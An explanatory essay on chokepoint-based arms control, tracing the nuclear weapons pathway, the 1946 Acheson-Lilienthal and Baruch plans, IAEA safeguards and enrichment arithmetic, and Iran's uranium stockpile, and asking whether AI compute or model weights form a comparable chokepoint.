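# Chokepoint Logic: Why Weapons Controls Target the Scarcest Input, and Whether AI Has One

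## The argument for controlling the hardest step

Chokepoint control is an approach to arms control in which governments concentrate on one input to a weapon instead of policing all of them. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. International inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, and mostly leave explosives, electronics and physics textbooks alone. Governments have taken a similar approach to chemical weapon precursors and biological agents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for handling advanced AI as a national security problem, would treat AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Whether that makes sense depends on why the approach suits uranium.

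A weapons pathway is the series of steps and inputs that leads from raw materials and knowledge to a usable weapon. A chokepoint is a step or input that every practical route requires and that outsiders can watch or withhold. Supply-side controls limit access to materials, equipment or knowledge, while other measures, such as security guarantees, reduce a state's desire for the weapon.

### The nuclear pathway in outline

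According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), building a bomb requires a design, fissile material, non-nuclear parts such as explosives and triggers, some way of checking that everything works, and then assembly and delivery. The "major technical barrier" is the fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most states could manage the design; American college students have produced plausible ones from unclassified information. Assembly is less demanding, and so is delivery by aircraft, ship or truck, though fitting a warhead to a missile is harder.

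Official and expert sources agree almost unanimously that obtaining the fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Weapons Technology*, part of a US military list of critical technologies from 1998, ranks getting enough of it as "the most formidable obstacle" and adds that building a bomb no longer requires any basic research. In the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an expert committee found that acquiring enough highly enriched uranium is "the most difficult step" in building an improvised device. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, call producing the material the most challenging part of the work. Cote (1996) went furthest in *A Primer on Fissile Materials and Nuclear Weapon Design*, arguing that the difficulty of obtaining the material is the only obstacle, because a simple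 weapon is easy to design and needs no test.

These statements are less independent than they look. *National Insecurity* (Chesney 1997), a law review article with the fullest version of the chokepoint argument, quotes an "overwhelming consensus" that material is the main obstacle, but its source for that consensus is Cote. The spending record is better evidence. According to Grape and colleagues, producing uranium and plutonium for weapons accounted for about 80% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs. *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* (Bunn 2021) puts the share at more than 90% of the effort. The two figures may measure different things, but either is high enough to support the argument.

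The difficulty of the other steps depends on who is building the weapon, though. Chesney and the National Academies are writing about terrorists, who need one crude device. A state that wants a dependable arsenal has more trouble with those steps. Iraq spent several years on the non-nuclear components and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, had still not succeeded when the 1991 Gulf War began. Even the hardest step can still be achievable. South Africa built six simple devices for less than $1 billion, with at most 400 people and its own technology.

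The definitions used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, nonetheless reflect this view of the material. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines an "acquisition path" as a sequence of steps by which a state could get enough suitable nuclear material, in metal form, for one explosive device. The path ends there, before the weapon is built. The agency's inspection criteria from the 1990s also assume that inspectors cannot rule out a state's ability to turn diverted material into a form that a weapon could use, so in effect inspectors assume that a state with the material can complete the remaining steps.

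### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A control regime has limited inspectors, money and political credit, so it cannot press equally hard on every step.
2. A pathway fails if any one necessary step fails.
3. The steps differ greatly in difficulty.
4. Therefore effort does most at the hardest necessary step.

The first premise is easy to accept. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That averages a little over two per location, and the agency expects its workload to grow.

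The second premise is true but proves less than people tend to assume. If a regime could completely and permanently deny a builder any one necessary step, whether the design, the trigger or the truck, there would be no bomb. The reason to target the hardest step is that real controls leak, which the premises leave unsaid. A builder who loses an easy step can repeat it elsewhere, cheaply and probably undetected, while losing a hard step may end the project.

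Chesney reaches the same conclusion by listing seven things that a nuclear terrorist needs and eliminating all but fissile material. The other six are technical knowledge, funds, equipment, transport, willpower and credibility. The knowledge is in the open literature, and censoring the internet would not make it secret again. An official American estimate put the funds needed at under $1 million. An ordinary vehicle could probably carry the device. Governments can do little about willpower, and a terrorist could gain credibility by handing over a sample of the fissile material.

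### A worked example with invented costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon takes three steps: a design that costs 1, assembly that costs 2, and material that costs 97. The regime has the resources to double the cost of one step, which is roughly the effect of seizing its product once and forcing the builder to start that step again.

| Situation | Builder's cheapest total |
|---|---|
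| No controls | 1 + 2 + 97 = 100 |
| Design costs double | 2 + 2 + 97 = 101 |
| Assembly costs double | 1 + 4 + 97 = 102 |
| Material costs double | 1 + 2 + 194 = 197 |
| Material costs double, but a second route yields it for 10 | 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 |
| Material costs double, but someone who has it sells it for 5 | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |
| Anyone can copy existing material for nothing | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |

A builder with a budget of 150 would hardly notice controls on design or assembly. Controls on the material stop the project.

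If a second process yields the same material for 10, the builder would never have paid 97, and controlling the expensive process achieves nothing. Even a more expensive alternative weakens the control. With a second route at 120, a perfect block on the first raises the total only from 100 to 123. Blocking one route adds no more to the builder's costs than the difference between that route and the next cheapest, so a regime does better to control something that all the routes share.

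*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) turns this into a formal model. One side chooses which tasks to delay, within limits on resources such as money, labor and "diplomatic goodwill". The other side sees those delays, chooses among three ways of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), pays to speed up some tasks, and finishes as early as it can. In the case study, which has about 200 tasks and fictitious costs, the project takes 260 weeks if undisturbed. Delaying the two best-chosen tasks stretches it to 356 weeks if the builder fails to notice, and to 348 if the builder knows exactly which delays are coming and replans everything. Foresight saves only eight weeks because a task called "cascade loading" occurs in all three enrichment methods, so the builder can't avoid it by switching between them. Every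 good plan the model found for delaying the project included that task.

Chesney, writing when the collapse of the Soviet Union had left large stocks badly guarded, worried about the sale of finished material. He quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who said such a sale lets buyers "leap over the hardest part of acquiring nuclear weapons". Controls on production do not cover material that already exists. The National Academies put world stocks in 2022 at about 1,250 tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 tons of separated plutonium. The uranium alone would be enough for about 50,000 devices at 25 kilograms each. CSIS's *Defining Disarmament* explains that breaking up a piece of fissile metal barely affects its use in a weapon, because machining it again is trivial compared with producing it. A separate report from the Carnegie Endowment concluded that states should guard all such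 material as strictly as they guard the weapons.

The example does exaggerate in one respect, because it counts cost but not time. When Brown and colleagues let their builder buy the uranium instead of making it, the project still took 208 weeks, compared with 260. Much of the other work normally goes on alongside enrichment and still has to be done without it. A step can therefore take up most of the budget but only a fifth of the schedule, so even if the material is "90% of the effort," a thief who has it is not necessarily 90% of the way to a bomb.

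### Scarce inputs and controllable ones

The conclusion refers to the hardest step, but Philip Heymann, the Harvard law professor whose work Chesney builds on, wrote that prevention should focus on the steps "that can be made most difficult at a reasonable cost". Heymann's rule depends on how much harder outsiders can make a step, not only on how hard it already is. Willpower may well be the scarcest thing on Chesney's list, since very few groups have seriously tried to build a bomb, but Chesney drops it because inspectors can't control it.

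Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference with a project of six tasks, five of which form the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. Interfering with any one of those five delays the project by two weeks. Interfering with the sixth can delay the project by four weeks, even though that task has two weeks to spare, because interference can hold it up for six. The military planners who were given such problems typically chose to target the critical path.

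Fissile material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain, and it is also physical and countable. The case for controlling AI chips relies more on their being physical and countable. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that compute (computing power) largely determines what AI systems can do, and that chips can be controlled directly in a way that algorithms and data cannot. That could be a good reason to control chips even if something else turned out to be scarcer. But that argument differs from the one about uranium, and people who draw the analogy do not always notice which one they are making.

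### Five tests

Each way in which the example went wrong gives a question to ask of any proposed chokepoint.

1. Is the step necessary? If a practical route goes round it, the control is worth only the extra cost of the detour.

2. Is the step hard compared with the rest? The comparison is with the other steps on the same pathway. Had the costs been 33, 33 and 34, there would be little reason to prefer one target to another.

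3. Can outsiders detect the step and withhold what it needs? Difficulty helps here, since big industrial efforts tend to show, but it is no guarantee. Grape and colleagues note that satellites may pick out a reactor by its cooling towers or its plume of waste heat, while an enrichment plant can be compact and give off much less. Lists of forbidden equipment have a weakness of their own: they consistently lag behind what is on the world market, according to *Nuclear Weapons Technology*.

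4. Can outsiders tell permitted use from prohibited use? Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium have only "a few nonmilitary applications", in the words of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, so a stock of either calls for an explanation. An input that every factory uses does not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the comparison, reports a similar worry about AI: future verification may depend on making permitted systems technically distinguishable from restricted ones.

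5. Must each new entrant repeat the step, or can newcomers copy its product? Ten builders who each make their own material spend 1,000 in the example. If the first can share a perfect copy for nothing, all ten together spend 127, and a control on the hard step has one chance to work.

For fissile material, the answer to the last question is clear, because a kilogram in one bomb is not available for another. The question is harder for AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment and finds the comparison "encouraging", but concedes that the release of a trained model has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concedes that anyone who gets access to a model can copy it and pass it on, free of the physical constraints on fissile material.

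### The terms for AI

Developers build a large AI model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns from very large amounts of data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, which the developer splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

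Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The US telecommunications agency NTIA uses the term "open foundation model" for open-weight models powerful enough to pose serious risks, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model can meet that definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

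Two other techniques start from an existing model. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller set of data to adapt it to a task. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's outputs, so that it gains some of the same abilities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard estimate is

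C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, which for present purposes means the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so four more.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models include an annex on training compute. One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

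Suppose someone then downloads such a model and fine-tunes all its weights on 33 million tokens, a hypothetical but ordinary amount. The same formula gives about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original run. The formula covers only a single training run, so it leaves out failed experiments and, for distillation, the compute that went into the model supplying the outputs.

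## The 1946 plan for international control of uranium

In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had just set up a commission to work out how to eliminate them. The American government needed a proposal for the commission, so a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, consulted a five-member panel. The panel consisted of its chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency; three business executives; and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer did the most to shape the result, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

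*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, made the first full case for controlling nuclear weapons through their materials. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues prepared it in about seven weeks.

### Why the board rejected a ban with inspectors

The board unanimously gave up its initial idea of a treaty in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked that they complied. Peaceful and military work, the consultants wrote, are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A country that mines uranium and makes reactor fuel from it has already done much of the work needed to build a bomb. If a treaty bans only the remaining steps, other countries have to trust that country's intentions, and a neighbor that doubts them has a reason to start its own secret program.

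The board doubted that enough inspectors could solve this. It quoted an estimate that an agency would need 300 inspectors to have any real hope of catching diversion at one diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. They would have to check people as well as meters, question staff regardless of rank, and keep track of where scientists (and probably students) were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It also doubted that good people would apply, since the job offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who do nothing but inspect also fall behind the technology, so they can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

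The staffing objection looks weakest today, because the safeguards system that governments later built relies on inspectors visiting nationally run plants. The point about overlap has held up better.

In 1946 outsiders could not reliably tell a peaceful uranium programme from a military one, so Barnard and colleagues proposed changing what would be illegal. A new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's useful uranium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would no longer have to work out what a mine was for. Every government would have to give up the right to mine or enrich uranium for itself.

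### A problem with boundaries

Such an Authority needs something definite to own, and the board thought uranium met that need. It remarked that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material. It mentioned clay because the press had attributed to a high official the prediction that people would soon be extracting atomic energy from it.

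The board based its case for controlling uranium on physics. Only the lightest and the heaviest atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale. Fusing light nuclei takes conditions like those inside the sun, which nobody in 1946 knew how to reproduce. Splitting a heavy nucleus releases neutrons, and if those neutrons split further nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. Uranium was the only natural substance that could keep such a chain reaction going. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Perfect control of uranium would therefore have been enough, but the board included thorium as well in case some uranium escaped control.

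Mining uranium is much easier than enriching it or producing plutonium, but both of those processes start from uranium ore. In the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the commission's scientific advisers described mining as an essentially conventional operation, smaller than many other kinds of mining. The board wanted the Authority to take control of ore before anything else, so its first line of defense was at a step that every route to a bomb required, rather than at the hardest step.

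The plan was weakest on geology. The board hoped that rich deposits occurred only in special conditions, which would let surveyors rule out much of the world. But the commission's scientists pointed out that uranium also turns up as a by-product of other metals, mainly vanadium, and in old mine waste and slag, so a country could have some uranium without having a uranium mine. The board wanted arrangements that would hold for a decade or two and did not claim that its boundaries would last forever. It argued that adding a new material to a working system would be easier than setting up the system in the first place.

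### "Safe" and "dangerous" activities

A monopoly over everything atomic would have been "hard to live under", as the board put it in a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. So it divided the field. An activity counted as dangerous if the installation, either as it stood or after subtle alterations, solved one of the three main problems of making atomic weapons:

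1. providing the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium and uranium-235 in suitable quality and quantity;
3. using these materials to make weapons.

Amounts too small to matter for a bomb were exempt. Applied to the work that people expected to do with atomic energy, the test gave this result:

| Activity | Class | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
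| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little fuel, and too little power to make more |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium by any known method | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
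| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps turn the material into a weapon |

Countries and companies could do the safe work under license, while the Authority would do the dangerous work itself, including weapons research, because the board thought only the best-informed body in the world could tell which work was dangerous.

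The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because fuel for a licensed power reactor could come only from the Authority's own plants. The board estimated that for each kilowatt from a safe reactor, the dangerous reactors that made its fuel would have to produce about one more, so the Authority would have owned about half of any large atomic power industry.

### More than one point of control

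Barnard and colleagues wrote that every stage on every path from raw material to weapon needed some sort of control, and that outside control at any single point could never be reliable enough to serve as the only safeguard.

To see why that might be right, suppose a secret programme has to pass through four stages, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing it at each. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, which is better than a single control that works 80% of the time. The board argued, without calculating probabilities, that a programme running from the mine to the bomb would involve so many large and unusual undertakings that no country could hide the whole effort. The chances aren't really independent, though, because a government that is good at hiding one plant is probably good at hiding the next.

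This is only a partial departure from the chokepoint idea. The board's consultants wanted some control at every stage, mostly through ownership, but they expected that once the Authority owned the mines and ran the plants, it would need large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

The board also said that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The board thought this would probably always be true of such plants but added that it was "not a law of nature". That was a large concession, because a control that depends on plants being big and visible stops working when somebody builds a small one. The Authority therefore had to do its own research, so that it would be the first to know of such changes.

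The board also planned for the possibility that a country would seize the plants within its borders, since no UN guard could have held them against that country's army. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. But this would put plants that made bomb material in countries that had none before. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN that June, thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it could seize a working plant.

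The consultants put much less weight on secrecy. The basic science was already known around the world, and an international Authority could not work without the information that was still secret. Acheson's committee estimated that the first round of American disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year programme by as much as a year. The consultants could accept that because they expected the American lead to depend increasingly on physical plants and stocks rather than on secret knowledge.

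### Denaturing

Both kinds of reactor on the safe list were to run on denatured fuel. Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that it still works as fuel but is hard to use in a bomb. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so recovering the bomb material would require an isotope separation plant like those at Oak Ridge. If denaturing worked well, the Authority could lease fuel to laboratories and power companies worldwide and do very little checking afterwards.

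The board wrote that no known method would make an effective explosive from denatured material, but that a country could remove the added isotope with complex installations smaller than those at Oak Ridge, and that new discoveries might change the position. The State Department published the report on March 28, 1946, but much of the public heard a simpler version. Because the technical facts were secret, readers could not judge how much safety denaturing offered.

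General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called a group of its leading scientists together to clear this up. The State Department (1946) released their statement on April 9. Its twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both sat on the board and were now correcting readers of their own report. The scientists wrote that a system based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and the board had never claimed that it could. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plants already existed. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would be unwise to count on even one year. With some materials, the added isotope would not rule out a weapon, though it would make the weapon much less effective. The scientists still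 expected denaturing to be useful within the wider plan.

The main weakness of denaturing is that it delays a bomb by one to three years only if the builder has no separation plant. It therefore relies on control of enrichment and cannot replace it. The added isotope in effect makes the builder repeat enrichment, the hard step, on a smaller scale, and a builder who has already paid for the equipment can do that fairly cheaply. For any treatment of this kind, including the safeguards that developers train into open-weight AI models, it matters how long someone who has prepared in advance would need to remove it.

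### The Baruch Plan and the deadlock

Baruch, who had served several presidents, addressed the UN commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work, and conceded that the public had overestimated denaturing. He also proposed that the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

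The 12-month estimate was part of his case for this demand, which became one of the most politically contentious in the plan. If a country could go from seizing a plant to having a bomb within a year, or sooner with secret preparation, a long debate in the Security Council might use up all the warning time.

The two sides also disagreed about which steps should come first. Baruch offered to stop making American bombs and dispose of the existing ones once the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied with a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946) reported in an American diplomatic telegram. The board had already rejected a similar idea, a ban on weapons that left the materials in national hands. But the Soviet Union had an understandable reason to dislike the American plan. It would have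 had to admit foreign surveyors and give up its own programme, while the United States kept its bombs for a period nobody had yet fixed. The board had assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, their country would still be ahead.

Meanwhile the commission asked scientific advisers from its 12 member countries whether effective control was possible. After meeting almost daily in August, they reported that they could find no scientific basis for supposing that control was not technologically feasible. They left the question of political feasibility to others. The Soviet member voted for the report but called most of its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because the group had worked from limited information. This was a fair objection, since the group had seen only published material.

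The UN Atomic Energy Commission then examined the pathway stage by stage, and its conclusions were closer to modern chokepoint thinking than the board's plan. It found that the agency need not own the mines, because inspection would be enough at mines and mills if inspectors had full access and their own means of weighing and testing. Inspection would not be enough at enrichment plants and most plants that extracted plutonium, so the agency had to run them. One important reason was that inspectors check a plant by comparing what goes in with what comes out, and at these plants the comparison was too unreliable. If the error in the accounts is larger than the amount needed for a bomb, inspectors can miss a theft of that size.

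The commission considered it almost impossible to detect people secretly making bombs, the last step in the pathway, so it was vital to stop them from accumulating nuclear fuel. In nine months, the emphasis had shifted from ore to fissile material, partly because the later steps were so hard to detect.

None of this produced an agreement. The commission sent its report, including the clauses against the veto, to the Security Council on December 31, 1946. The Soviet representative had taken no part in discussing the draft, and the Polish representative saw no benefit in any report before the great powers agreed on principles. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the later negotiations. The Security Council returned the problem to the commission in March 1947. The commission's second report, that September, settled nothing, and in its third, in May 1948, it admitted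 a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judged that the plan "failed politically", and that seems right, since no technical objection stopped it. The Soviet papers described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they didn't want one, a better technical account of uranium would hardly have changed their minds.

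The technical argument was partly to blame for the deadlock, because it led the board to conclude that only international ownership would work. That meant asking rivals to hand over their mines and reactors before they trusted each other. Wu lists "excessive" American reliance on a technical plan, and a lack of attention to what the Soviet Union required, among the distinctive features of the negotiations. The deadlock did not refute the board's claim that every route to a bomb ran through uranium, but the board's further claim, that an international owner could use that fact to provide security, was never tested.

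## Enriched uranium under international safeguards

The world more or less adopted the system that the 1946 board had rejected, in which nations keep their own nuclear plants and inspectors check them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, it keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

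The treaty sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium, provided the purpose is peaceful and the member declares the material. Inspectors therefore have a narrower job than the one that worried the board. They check that declared uranium and plutonium are still where they should be, and look for signs of undeclared material.

### Keeping the accounts

The board wanted control to begin at the mine, but under the NPT it begins later. According to the IAEA's glossary, ore is exempt, and the full safeguards procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel.

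From that point the state reports what each plant held at the start of a period, what came in and what went out. Inspectors compare the resulting balance with what they find on site. The two should match exactly in a store of finished fuel assemblies, but they rarely do in a plant that handles gas, powder or liquid, because every measurement has some error and some material stays in the pipes.

Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits. Without these measures, an operator could borrow material from another plant for an inspection or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. The IAEA lists both as concealment methods. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of uranium can reveal how highly it was enriched in that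 building.

This system originally focused on sites that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities, including its uranium mines, and opens more places to inspectors. Signing is voluntary, and many of the states that cause the most concern have had reasons not to sign.

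Exporting countries added separate controls after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A group of them, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed on a "trigger list" of specialized nuclear items that members export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use equipment, such as certain machine tools, that also has ordinary industrial uses. The lists are meant to make it harder to build plants hidden from inspectors, and how well they work depends on how easily a state can build its own centrifuges.

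### Significant quantities and inspection intervals

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 42 kg enriched to 60%. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tons of natural uranium.

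These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, but they are not especially cautious. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. When the IAEA estimates this "conversion time," it assumes that the state has already built the facilities, rehearsed with harmless substitutes, and made the non-nuclear parts.

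| Material | Conversion time | Usual inspection interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb components. Otherwise, an inspection might discover a theft only after the bomb is finished. By this standard, monthly inspections are too infrequent for metal. A well-prepared state could take the metal the day after an inspection and finish the components nearly three weeks before the next one.

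### The work already done in a part-enriched stock

The IAEA's categories jump at 20%, but the work of enrichment has no such jump. Enrichment is a kind of sorting. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the others, which leaves the 7 in a group of 175. To get from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. (This ignores the uranium-235 that the plant throws out by mistake.)

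Engineers count the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, defines them using a "value function", where x is the fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches a pure sample of either. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

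SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Here P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails (the depleted uranium left over) and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P.

Take one significant quantity at 90%, or 27.8 kg of uranium, made from natural uranium at 0.711%. Assume that the tails contain 0.3%. (The operator chooses this figure: stripping the tails further saves uranium but takes more work.) The plant needs 6,062 kg of feed and leaves 6,035 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 at 90%, 5.771 at 0.3% and 4.869 at 0.711%, so

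SWU = 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360

Repeating the calculation with uranium enriched to 4%, 20% or 60% as the feed gives the work that remains. The last column below assumes a hypothetical plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | SWU still to do | Share of work already done | Time in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,062 kg | 5,360 | 0% | 391 days |
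| 4% | 673 kg | 1,806 | 66% | 132 days |
| 20% | 126 kg | 513 | 90% | 37 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 | 98% | 9 days |

Uranium enriched to about 4% is ordinary fuel for power reactors, and it has already received two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Assuming a tails assay of 0.2% raises the total to about 6,300 SWU but changes none of the percentages by more than about two points.

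Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from what it already has. The last column gives a rough estimate, which leaves out the days or weeks needed to rearrange the machines. It also excludes the time needed to build a weapon from the material. With the same plant, breakout time falls from 13 months to 9 days solely because of the material already in storage.

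A state in a hurry could finish even sooner if it had a large stock of 60% uranium, because it could leave more uranium-235 in the tails. With tails of 20% instead of 0.3%, it would need 49 kg of the 60% material instead of 42 kg, but only 62 SWU instead of 126.

A stock of enriched uranium also makes small plants dangerous. A secret plant one-tenth the size of the hypothetical one would need almost 11 years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, which would give foreign intelligence services a reasonable chance of finding it. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, it would need three months. Controls on production alone can therefore miss most of the danger. Pretrained AI weights raise a similar problem because they are also a partly finished product.

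The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped the number of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and limited enrichment to 3.67%. It also capped the stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Producing one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, would take about 740 kg of uranium at that enrichment, so Iran could legally hold less than a third of the feed for one bomb. American negotiators wanted a breakout time, the time needed to produce that amount, of about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

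### Iran before and after the strikes

By June 2025 Iran was in the bottom row of the table. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, including 6,024 kg enriched up to 5%, 184 kg up to 20%, and 440.9 kg up to 60%. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has ever built up a stock at 60%.

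Murphy (2026) writes in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that this 440.9 kg was enough for ten weapons, by the IAEA's yardstick, if enriched further. By the formula above, finishing the enrichment for all ten would take about 1,260 SWU, less than a quarter of the work needed to produce enough material for one bomb from natural uranium.

Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Both statements can be true, because a stock of uranium enriched to 60% shortens the path to a bomb whether or not its owner has decided to build one.

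Until the strikes, the IAEA kept very good accounts of Iran's declared uranium. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. It knew much less about the centrifuges. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they all were.

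The bombing campaign lasted 12 days, and the United States joined on June 22. It destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections in September, but Iran declared it terminated in November.

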